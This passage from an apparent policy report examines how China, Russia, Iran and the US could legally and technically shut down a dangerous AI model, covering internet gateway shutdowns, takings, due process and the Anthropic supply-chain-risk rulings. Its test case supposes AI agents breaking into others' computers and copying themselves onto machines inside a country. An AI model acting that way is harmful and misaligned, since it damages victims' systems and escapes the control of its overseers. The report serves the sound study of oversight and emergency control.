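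Companies also withdraw products before officials order them to. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the most popular chatbots, let users create AI characters with fixed personalities. Both companies decided to close these features by July 15, 2026, when new rules on humanlike AI took effect. Qwen disabled its humanlike and user-created agents on July 10, and Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

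Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Doubao gave users until October 15 to save their conversations before it permanently deleted them. The notice helped users, but deleting data on the same schedule after a security incident could destroy evidence. An order to stop a service should therefore also specify which data the company must keep.

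### Emergency and mobilization laws

If a cybersecurity incident causes a wider public emergency, Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law directs officials to handle it under the Emergency Response Law, which China revised in 2024. For accidents, that law lets the government in charge of the response ban or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, close premises, and halt business activities that could make the harm worse. Its drafters had factories and chemical plants in mind, but the wording also fits data centers. Measures must be proportionate to the danger, and where officials have a choice, they must use those that do less damage to people's rights.

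The national emergency plan, published in February 2025 in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, mentions AI only once, listing "AI security" among the things officials should monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial activity. It creates no special procedure for a dangerous model, but it makes the CAC responsible for coordinating the response to cybersecurity incidents. It also tells officials to escalate "decisively" when an event is improbable but extremely dangerous. The Communist Party's leadership and the State Council make the decisions in the worst emergencies.

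The national cybersecurity standards committee issued more detailed guidance that September. Its guide to emergencies at generative AI services divides incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks them by severity, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guide covers management and technical measures. It does not give officials new powers, but a company that has followed it should at least have a plan for handling such incidents.

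The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 applies to threats to China's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, normally decides whether to mobilize. If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act first and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. The government can then take control of whole industries, including telecommunications, information networks and energy, and requisition civilian property. These powers would easily cover a data center, but a domestic accident with a faulty model would be unlikely to justify mobilization.

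### Reporting deadlines

Officials can use these powers only if they learn of an incident in time. Under rules in force since November 1, 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major energy, transport and finance networks, must report a serious incident to their supervising department and the police within one hour. For the two most serious levels, the department must then alert the national authorities within 30 minutes (Mayer Brown, 2025). Other companies have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office, which has one more hour to pass on the most serious cases. Central government bodies have two hours (DLA Piper, 2025), and anyone who suspects a crime must also tell the local police.

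These deadlines are far shorter than the 15 days in the American House bill or the 24 hours in the British cyber bill. But the rules define an incident by harm to a network, its data or its services, so a developer whose agents broke into someone else's computers could say that nothing had happened to its own network. The first report might therefore come from a victim that did not know an AI system was responsible.

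### What a company can challenge

A company can ask the authorities to reconsider an order within 60 days, or generally sue within six months. Neither step automatically suspends the order. A court can suspend it to prevent irreparable harm, but not if that would seriously damage the public interest. If the order came from the CAC's national office, any request for reconsideration would have to go to that same office.

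Before officials suspend a company's business as a punishment, the company also has five working days to request a hearing. Officials could avoid this delay by presenting the order as an emergency measure under Article 57. A restriction on a whole region would be even harder to challenge, because the State Council would have approved it and courts cannot hear cases about national defense and other "acts of state".

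Chinese courts also work under the Communist Party's leadership, and large technology companies rarely sue their regulators. When the CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in July 2022, the company publicly accepted the decision. Faced with an order, a Chinese developer would be more likely to negotiate than to prepare a court challenge while complying, as an American developer might.

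### Weights that have already left China

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have published the weights of powerful models. Chinese officials could order a company to remove the weights from its own pages and stop releasing updates, but they could not make a foreign university that had already downloaded them delete its copy.

Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law gives China its main power over people abroad. According to HSF Kramer, it covered only attacks on China's critical infrastructure before 2026, but now applies to any foreign activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity. If the consequences are severe, the police ministry and other departments can freeze assets or impose "other necessary sanctions". This could deter a foreign company with a bank account in Shanghai from running a dangerous Chinese model, but not a criminal with no property in China. Article 77 probably does not cover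 someone who only keeps a copy of the weights, because that alone is unlikely to endanger a network.

Officials can also have Chinese carriers block a foreign service, which would protect some Chinese users but leave the model running. They can therefore control the weights reliably only by restricting them before release. In July 2026, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI but said in the same speech that AI must remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

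### The test case with a Chinese developer

The leading American developers do not offer their models in mainland China, so suppose instead that the developer is a company in Hangzhou. It rents servers in Guizhou, a southwestern province with many large data centers. The other facts stay the same.

At six o'clock, officials could use Article 57 to order both the developer and the compute operator to stop the model. The operator wants a valid written order, which the regulator could send without going to court. The model could be off well before midnight, even if the developer still refused. Coordination is the most likely cause of delay, because the developer and the servers are in different provinces. The CAC's national office could resolve this by giving the order itself.

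The same order could forbid the developer from running its stored copy anywhere. If the developer also rented servers in Singapore, the order would still bind the company and its executives in Hangzhou, but not the Singaporean operator.

Officials would have less trouble getting the evidence than in the United States or Britain. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, though these may not include every prompt and answer. Under Article 30, operators must give the police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance" when they lawfully investigate crimes or protect national security. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data for the same purposes after official approval, which does not involve a judge. That requirement is probably broad enough to cover model weights.

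The developer could object that the evidence was weak, but only to the officials who had just signed the order or, much later, to a court. If officials had overreacted to a minor fault, customers might be without the model for weeks before anyone independent reviewed the decision. If the developer had already published the model's weights, copies could still be running in other countries.

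## Russia and Iran: central state control of internet routing

Most shutdown powers depend on someone obeying the order. Russia and Iran have partly avoided this by putting state-controlled equipment on the routes that internet traffic takes, so officials can block traffic without waiting for each company to act. In January 2026, Iran cut off almost its entire population from the global internet in just over two hours. But neither government built its system to stop a dangerous AI model, which would keep running on its servers even if traffic to it were blocked.

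### Two ways to cut off a network

Each network announces which internet addresses it can deliver traffic to, and routers use these announcements to choose a path for the traffic. Officials can cut off a network by withdrawing its announcements, or by leaving them in place and discarding the traffic when it arrives.

Discarding traffic is more precise than withdrawing route announcements, because officials can let some traffic through. Madory (2026) explains in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* that if Iran had withdrawn all its announcements in January 2026, the whole country would have become unreachable, as Egypt did in 2011. Iran kept most of them, so the government could give approved users full access while blocking everyone else.

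### Russia's sovereign internet law

President Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law 90-FZ, known as the sovereign internet law, in May 2019. Its sponsors said Russia needed protection from an aggressive American cybersecurity strategy. The law requires telecom operators to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, supplies and controls remotely. The equipment inspects traffic and can slow or block it.

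In March 2021, Roskomnadzor used the equipment to slow down Twitter. The filter targeted "t.co", the address of Twitter's link-shortening service, and at first also slowed other sites whose names contain those characters, such as microsoft.com and reddit.com. A hastily written filter against an AI service could also affect unrelated sites.

The law also lets Roskomnadzor take over central management of the public network when it is threatened. The current rules are in Decree 1667 of October 2025, which replaced a 2020 decree. They took effect on March 1, 2026, and run for six years. Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet* describes two kinds of threat. Threats to stability come from natural or man-made outside influences. Threats to security include deliberate actions from inside or outside Russia, and the spread of information that Russian law restricts.

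The Moscow Times' *After Expanding Online Control, Lawmaker Insists Russia Will Stay Connected* (2025) lists large outages, cyberattacks, failures of critical infrastructure and loss of access to other networks among the triggers for state control of the network. Break-ins by AI agents would qualify as cyberattacks, so Russian officials would not need a threat of war, whereas an American president would need one to close cables under section 706. But a government that can take control of the network because of forbidden information can also use that power against its critics.

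Once central management begins, Roskomnadzor and the Ministry of Digital Development can order telecom companies to isolate or reroute traffic. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, helps coordinate. Companies must carry out the orders and tell Roskomnadzor if they cannot, according to Digital Policy Alert. They may also route traffic around the filtering equipment during certain malfunctions.

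Russia has tested how parts of the country would function without foreign connections. In December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services for about a day. A lawmaker said in November 2025 that the government had no plans to disconnect the whole country. Doing so would be technically harder than in Iran, because many more companies carry traffic across Russia's borders.

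### Russia's mobile internet shutdowns

Russia's largest shutdowns have affected mobile phones. Officials have blocked mobile internet in many regions since at least spring 2025, usually citing Ukrainian drone attacks, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The restrictions in Nizhny Novgorod began in May 2025 and were still in place in March 2026. The research firm Top10VPN estimated that Russian shutdowns in 2025 lasted a combined 37,166 hours and affected 146 million people (Context, 2026).

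In March 2026, the restrictions extended to central Moscow for almost three weeks. People without a fixed connection could not use maps, taxi apps or messaging services, and many shops could not take card payments. The cost was large, but estimates of it vary too widely to give a reliable figure. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) puts the cost to local businesses at up to 1 billion rubles (about $12 million) a day. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the Internet Protection Society, a Russian digital-rights group, calculated that the mobile outages alone caused losses of up to 4.8 billion rubles a day.

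During many shutdowns, phones can still reach a list of approved websites, all with infrastructure in Russia, including government services, banks and large shops. Users told Human Rights Watch that even these sites sometimes failed to load. More than 60% of mobile internet sessions between January and June 2026 took place under restrictions, according to the Russian technology site CNews. In some regions, mobile traffic fell by 40%. The shutdowns continued into the autumn, when they pushed state companies back to landline phones (Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026)).

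These shutdowns are weak evidence that Russia could isolate an AI model, because data centers use fixed lines, which the government has mostly left alone. Mobile operators also seem to have done much of the work themselves. *Moscow's not calling* (Prokopenko and Kolyandr) reports that operators were restricting their networks on orders from above. The shutdowns do show how much disruption a government will accept, and for how long, once it has an easy way to impose it.

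### Iran's gateways and national network

Iran has much tighter control because almost all its international traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). A research institute known as IPM runs a second, smaller gateway, mainly for universities. Private internet providers depend on TIC for their foreign connections, so officials can cut those connections without the providers' help.

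Iran has also built a domestic network, the National Information Network, to keep local services working when the country is disconnected from the global internet. When Madory helped map it in 2012, it used private internet addresses that computers abroad could not reach. Banks and government offices can keep operating on this network during a shutdown, so the government can sustain a long one more easily.

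It is less clear who has the final say. The Supreme National Security Council, which the president chairs, claims more authority than the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which normally sets internet policy. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) describes how their rivalry became public when the government tried to end the 2026 shutdown. On May 12, President Masoud Pezeshkian created a special committee on internet policy. It voted 9–2 on May 25 to restore access, and restoration began the next day. An administrative court then suspended the resolution that created the committee, but restoration continued. A legal expert on state television argued that only the Supreme Leader could authorize full access.

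Officials disconnected the country in an evening, but starting to reconnect it took them two weeks and involved a committee and a dispute with a court. An AI shutdown order could be similarly hard to reverse if it had no expiry date and did not say who could lift it.

### Four shutdowns, from 2019 to 2026

| Shutdown | Circumstances | Main method | Depth | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Protests over fuel prices | Withdrawing announcements and blocking traffic | Near-total loss of foreign access | About five days, longer on some networks |
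| June 2025 | War with Israel | Filtering at the gateway | International traffic down about 90% | Four days to two weeks, depending on the definition |
| January 2026 | Nationwide protests | Discarding traffic at the gateway | Traffic effectively zero | 17 to 20 days |
| February 28 to May 26, 2026 | US and Israeli attacks | Discarding traffic at the gateway | About 1% of normal | 88 days |

During Iran's 2019 shutdown, internet providers disconnected at different times. The monitoring group NetBlocks found that connectivity was still at 7% of its normal level after 12 hours. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, calls withdrawing route announcements a "blunt force" tool.

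By June 2025, officials were working mainly through the gateway. They redirected requests for foreign websites, allowed only approved types of traffic and blocked many tools for evading censorship, according to Filterwatch (2025). *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* (Cui) reports that the shutdown spread in phases and that services recovered unevenly.

The January 2026 shutdown was much faster. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* shows that it began at about 8 p.m. local time on January 8 and that traffic fell by nearly 90% in the first half hour. Traffic was effectively zero two and a quarter hours after the decline began. These times are measured from the first measurable drop, so they exclude the time officials spent deciding and preparing.

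The January cutoff also disabled the national network, mobile phones and landlines (Filterwatch 2026). IODA cites the group Project Ainita, which thought the shutdown looked rushed because it took down domestic services that had stayed up in 2025. If so, officials cut off more than they needed to, including the national network they had built for use during such shutdowns.

The cutoff that began on February 28 lasted longer. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the number of Iranian devices visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 in early January to a sustained low of 10,000 to 11,000. Users regained service more slowly than the announcement suggested. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that in late May NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of its earlier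 level, but Kentik, Madory's company, put traffic at only about 40%.

The usual estimate of the cost is $40 million a day. The fact-checking site Factnameh calculated this by assuming that the digital economy makes up 4% of Iran's daily output of $1,016 million (ASL19 2026). The calculation counts the whole digital economy as lost and leaves out damage to other businesses, so the estimate could be too high or too low. An Iranian official, Afshin Kolahi, estimated direct losses of $30–40 million a day and total losses of $70–80 million a day (Arab Times 2026). Over 88 days, Factnameh's figure comes to about $3.5 billion and Kolahi's total to $6–7 billion.

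In a national survey the government published in May, 47.5% of respondents said the restrictions had hurt businesses or reduced incomes, and 36.1% reported disruption to education. Approved users could buy access to foreign sites through a service called Internet Pro. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* notes the government's claim that such tiered access protects the economy, but losses continued despite it.

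### How much this control would help against AI agents

Cutting Iran off from the global internet would stop AI agents on Iranian servers from reaching most targets abroad, but they could still attack Iranian hospitals and banks over the domestic network. To stop those attacks, officials would have to shut down the domestic network too, as they did in January, and the hospitals would lose service anyway.

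A cutoff at the gateway also does not stop traffic that bypasses it. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 98% of the observed routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, ran through foreign sites that TIC could not block. If a developer had copies of its model on such sites, foreign users and agents could keep using them. Satellite links such as Starlink also bypass the gateway. Starlink has operated in Iran without the government's permission for more than three years, although officials have jammed it in some cities.

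The system looks more useful for keeping out an attack from abroad. The Iranian government gave this kind of reason in 2025, saying it was stopping its enemies from using Iranian internet infrastructure, according to New Lines Magazine. There is little evidence of how well this worked. Iran's communications minister said in May 2026 that about 500 communications sites were attacked during that year's war. Filterwatch concludes that cyberattacks continued despite the shutdown, but the minister's figure may include physical attacks. A border filter would also do nothing about agents that had already copied themselves onto computers inside the country.

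Other governments would also struggle to check whether Iran had isolated a dangerous data center. Between 80% and 88% of Iranian address blocks stayed in the global routing tables during the 2026 shutdowns, so the tables gave almost no sign that traffic had stopped. After access returned, scans appeared to show 3.6 times as many Iranian devices as before, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to automatic replies from equipment at the gateway. Foreign officials would have to test the data center's connection directly, and ideally have someone inside the building.

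Neither Russia nor Iran could have built its routing controls during an emergency. Iran has spent well over a decade on its national network, and Russia started requiring its filtering equipment in 2019. A government without such controls when an AI attack began would have to contact its network carriers instead.

### Stated reasons and human-rights objections

Both governments say they restrict the internet to protect the public. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in March 2026 that the Moscow restrictions were lawful and would last "as long as necessary to ensure the citizens' safety". The drone threat is real, and drones can use mobile networks to navigate or send back video. This could justify a short local outage during an attack, but it poorly explains restrictions that last for months.

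Human Rights Watch argues that any internet restriction must have a proper legal basis and be necessary and proportionate, and that Russia's long shutdowns fail this test. Police detained at least 14 people on March 29 at a peaceful protest in Moscow against the restrictions, and authorities banned similar protests in at least 40 cities. Government officials responsible for the economy also worried about the damage, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2026).

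The objection is even stronger in Iran, where shutdowns have hidden state violence. Amnesty International said that the 2019 blackout created a "web of impunity", and SBS (2026) reports that thousands of people died during the protests of January 2026. Internet Society (2026) cites a UN Human Rights Council resolution that calls on governments to stop deliberately disrupting internet access. An order to disconnect one data center would affect far fewer people and be much easier to justify. But the equipment that lets a government carry out such an order quickly also makes it easy to cut off a whole city's internet access, which Russia and Iran have both done repeatedly.

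### The test case in Russia and Iran

Leading American developers do not serve either country, so suppose a Russian developer rents servers in a data center near Moscow. At six o'clock, Roskomnadzor could treat the break-ins as a cyberattack and use its filtering equipment to block the servers' addresses. If officials knew the right addresses, this could stop most of the agents' traffic within minutes, whatever the developer or the compute operator thought of the evidence. Attacks on other customers in the same building might continue, because that traffic might not pass through the equipment.

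The routing rules cover only traffic, so officials would do better to use police powers to turn off the servers. Once a criminal case is open, a Russian investigator can generally order a search of business premises without a judge's approval. Police could then copy the logs and model weights and switch off the machines. The developer could restart the model from its own copy on other servers, and the filters would not block it until officials found the new addresses.

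If the developer and the data center were in Iran, TIC could block the servers' foreign connections at the gateway. If officials did not know which servers to block, they could cut off the whole country, about 90 million people, from the foreign internet well before midnight, judging by the January shutdown. The agents could still attack targets on the national network until someone went to the data center and turned off the servers.

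## Property, due process and speech limits on a shutdown order

Russian and Iranian officials can cut off a data center with little risk that a court will reverse the order or make the state pay compensation. In the United States, even when a statute clearly authorizes an order, the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes and give the owner a fair hearing, and bars it from punishing anyone for protected speech. Without a statute, the president may have no authority to give the order.

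### A president acting without a statute

The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Steel Seizure case. On April 8, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike would have closed them. He relied on his general powers as president rather than on a particular statute. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that those powers did not authorize the seizure.

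Courts now mostly use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action conflicts with the will of Congress. If Congress has neither authorized nor opposed the action, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances. Jackson thought Truman's order conflicted with the will of Congress, which had created other procedures for dealing with strikes and in 1947 had rejected a proposed power to seize plants.

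If a president ordered a frontier developer to shut down a model without citing a statute, the order might at first fall in the zone of twilight, because Congress has neither passed nor voted down the AI Kill Switch Act. One senator's objection to a similar bill is not a decision by Congress. But the developer would point to the limits Congress has set in existing law. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, section 706 of the Communications Act requires a threat of war before the president can close wire communication facilities, and Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire. A president who acted without meeting any of these conditions would be in a position much like Truman's when he seized the steel mills.

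The government could reply that none of those statutes is about AI, so Congress never considered the problem. It could also argue that the president has some constitutional power to repel a sudden attack. This second argument would be strong if a foreign army were directing the agents, but weak if an American company's product had malfunctioned.

The steel companies won quickly for a constitutional case, but one judge refused them a temporary restraining order the day after the seizure, and an appeals court suspended another judge's ruling in their favor. The Supreme Court decided the case 55 days after Truman's order. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted about a third of that time.

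A president would probably cite some statute, even one that fits poorly, and that makes a *Youngstown* claim harder to win. Anthropic brought such a claim in 2026 against President Trump's instruction that all federal agencies stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected it in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), although she ruled for Anthropic on most of its other claims. She cited a Supreme Court ruling that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. A developer would often do better to sue the agency that carried out the order under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency actions that go beyond the law.

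### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts are much more likely to find a taking if the government acquires or uses the property than if it only stops the owner from doing something dangerous.

In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), oil companies wanted payment for terminals in Manila that the US Army had destroyed in December 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The Supreme Court held that the government, which had already paid for the companies' fuel and vehicles, owed nothing for the terminals. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia make landowners cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards, without paying them for the lost trees.

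The facts of *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) are closer to a shutdown. The War Production Board closed gold mines in 1942. The closure lasted almost three years, but the owners received no compensation because the government had not occupied or used the mines. By the same reasoning, if a president closed a data center and left it idle, the government would probably owe the owner nothing.

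Owners have won takings cases when the government took property for itself or let other people use it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), federal rules required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up, and the Court called this a taking even though the growers could still sell the rest. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it found a taking in a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court made exceptions for reasonable safety inspections and lawful searches. Officials could therefore inspect a data center without paying, but would owe compensation if they took over its servers for government work.

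The rules for model weights are less settled. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property that the government can take by disclosing them. A developer could argue that it loses something valuable whenever officials copy its weights, even if it keeps the original. But the government generally does not pay for evidence. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court denied compensation to an innocent company after prosecutors held more than $150,000 worth of its medicines until the medicines expired. If investigators got the weights with a warrant and only tested them, the developer would probably receive nothing. It would have a much better claim if a government laboratory then used the model for its own work.

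### Temporary closures and the pandemic

Most shutdown orders would be temporary, which makes compensation less likely. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a case about a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court declined to treat temporary bans as automatic takings. Judges weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. They compare the loss with the value of the whole property over time, so the loss from a short closure looks small.

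Businesses that challenged closure orders during the COVID-19 pandemic mostly lost under this test. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the governor's closure order in April 2020, citing *Tahoe-Sierra*. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a Mississippi tanning salon closed for seven weeks. A business with no infected customers could fairly complain that it was bearing the cost of protecting everyone else. A developer whose own agents were breaking into computers would get less sympathy, but the other customers in its data center could make the same complaint as the salon.

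Landlords did better against the federal ban on evictions. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), an appeals court let them seek compensation because the ban had forced them to keep tenants who were not paying. That reasoning would not help a data-center owner, because an order to turn off servers does not force anyone to house an unwanted occupant. But the government had also argued that an unauthorized act cannot be a taking, and the court let the case continue even though the Supreme Court had already found that the ban probably exceeded the issuing agency's authority. If courts accepted the government's argument more widely, a company that proved a shutdown illegal could lose its claim to compensation.

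### What an 18-day closure might cost

Suppose officials close a data center for 18 days, as long as the June order lasted. The other numbers are invented. A developer rents the whole site, including its servers, for $500,000 a day and normally earns $4 million a day in profit from the model running there. A million users each pay $20 for 30 days of access. The lease excuses the developer from paying rent while the government keeps the site closed.

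| Who | Loss over 18 days | If officials leave the site idle | If officials use the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $9 million in rent | Probably nothing | About $9 million |
| Tenant (the developer) | $72 million in profit | Probably nothing | Probably nothing for lost profit |
| Users | $12 each, $12 million in total | Nothing from the government | Nothing from the government |

In an 18-day shutdown, the owner and the developer would each lose about 4.9% of a year's income from the site. Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a judge would probably consider that loss too small to be a taking, especially if the developer's agents had caused the emergency.

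If officials used the servers, the government would owe fair market rent. That money would go to the developer instead of the owner if the lease still required the developer to pay rent during the closure. The developer's lost profits would be much harder to recover, since compensation normally covers the value of the property taken, not the business that depended on it.

Users of a shut-down AI model have the weakest claim to compensation because they own no part of the model. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and one of the steelmaker's customers lost a valuable supply contract. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, and therefore owed the customer nothing. Users could ask the developer for a refund, but the terms of service might rule that out.

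The owner would normally have to bring a compensation claim this large in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but would not order the site reopened. A judge would therefore rarely stop a shutdown order because the government might owe compensation.

### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The Constitution also prohibits the government from depriving anyone of property without due process, which normally means notice and a chance to respond. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The Supreme Court held that the city didn't have to hold a hearing first, because people might eat the meat in the meantime. The owner could sue later and recover its losses if the poultry had been sound.

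*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) applied the same principle to an industrial shutdown. A federal law let inspectors immediately halt a mine that posed an imminent danger to the public. The Court upheld the law partly because it set standards for inspectors and gave mine owners a quick way to object. Officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, the same period the House kill-switch bill allows for reconsideration.

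The export-control letter to Anthropic provided much less protection against mistakes because it offered no hearing at any stage. The urgency of the threat could justify acting without notice at 5:21 p.m., but it would not justify refusing a hearing for the next 18 days.

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, courts decide how much process someone is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of that safeguard. In an AI emergency, a full hearing before the shutdown could be dangerously slow, but officials could often give the developer a written summary of the evidence and an hour to respond. In that time, the developer's engineers might spot an error or show that blocking one account would be enough.

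A company can usually see the unclassified evidence against it. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a company with Chinese owners had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them on national-security grounds. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, but had no right to the classified evidence. This right could be useful to an AI developer because logs of an attack may be unclassified even when the intelligence that led officials to them is secret.

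But a company that wins a procedural challenge may not get its service restored. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have let the Chinese technology company Hesai respond before calling it a "Chinese military company". The court sent the decision back to the Pentagon without canceling the label. A judge could similarly order officials to hold a proper hearing but let them keep a model offline until then.

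### Is a model speech?

If running a model counts as speech, the First Amendment also limits a shutdown order. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and the text that people use models to create, but not model weights. They discuss *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s challenge to a rule that required a licence to publish encryption software. The courts treated source code as speech, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion, so the ruling is not binding. Mark and Scher's distinction is plausible because programmers can read source code and learn from it in a way that nobody can with billions of weights, though a researcher who publishes weights for others to study could still claim to be communicating.

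Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The users' right is probably a developer's best argument, because it does not require a judge to decide whether a machine can speak.

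Even if the First Amendment protects the output, it probably would not prevent an order to stop break-ins. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar New York from closing an adult bookstore where prostitution was taking place, because the closure was aimed at the prostitution and not the books. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Court accepted that the law served an important interest, protecting data about 170 million American users, without being aimed at what they said. But Congress passed the TikTok law after long consideration, and a judge might defer less to an order that one official had written quickly.

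An order would be much harder to defend if officials issued it because they disliked a model's political answers, or if it prohibited researchers from publishing a discovery. Mark and Scher say that a classic prior restraint, an order forbidding speech in advance, requires a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think a licensing system for releasing models could survive with enough procedural protection. Lutnick's June letter imposed an open-ended licence requirement with no deadline for a decision. That would have been a serious weakness if a judge had treated access to Fable 5 as speech, as Legion LegalTech invited the court to do in its lawsuit.

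Officials cannot avoid these limits by pressuring a third party. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not coerce insurers into cutting ties with a group to punish the group's advocacy. The same rule would apply to an official who threatened a compute operator for serving a developer that had criticized the government.

### The rulings on Anthropic's "supply chain risk" label

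Two courts have reached different conclusions about whether the government unlawfully punished Anthropic, though neither case involved turning off a model. Both cases grew out of the February 2026 contract dispute in which Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. On February 27, the day Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, under two statutes that required it to sue in two different courts. CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

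Judge Lin ruled in California on August 27 that the measures were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In its memo, the government cited as a reason the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the disputed restrictions for two years and given it a security clearance. A day after the designation became final, the official who had called the company hostile emailed Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal. The government also admitted that Hegseth had no legal basis for the ban on all business between Anthropic and contractors.

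The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found a due-process violation. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to undisputed evidence, the company cannot access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and it could have explained this if asked. Judge Lin found no urgency that justified failing to ask.

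The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, in the case about the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. He pointed out that the Pentagon had included the company in a $200 million contract award despite its well-known views, and acted only after Anthropic refused a contract term, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear its response afterward.

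The majority also read the statute broadly. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the court held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. It found such a risk in Anthropic's control over how it trains each new version of Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. Her reading seems more natural if a supply chain risk is understood as a hidden threat, since Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in its contracts.

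The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond the Pentagon's own purchasing, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower statute. The two courts do disagree about motive. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's general views on AI safety, but it explains less well why officials counted the company's statements to the press against it in a memo.

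Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, which was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

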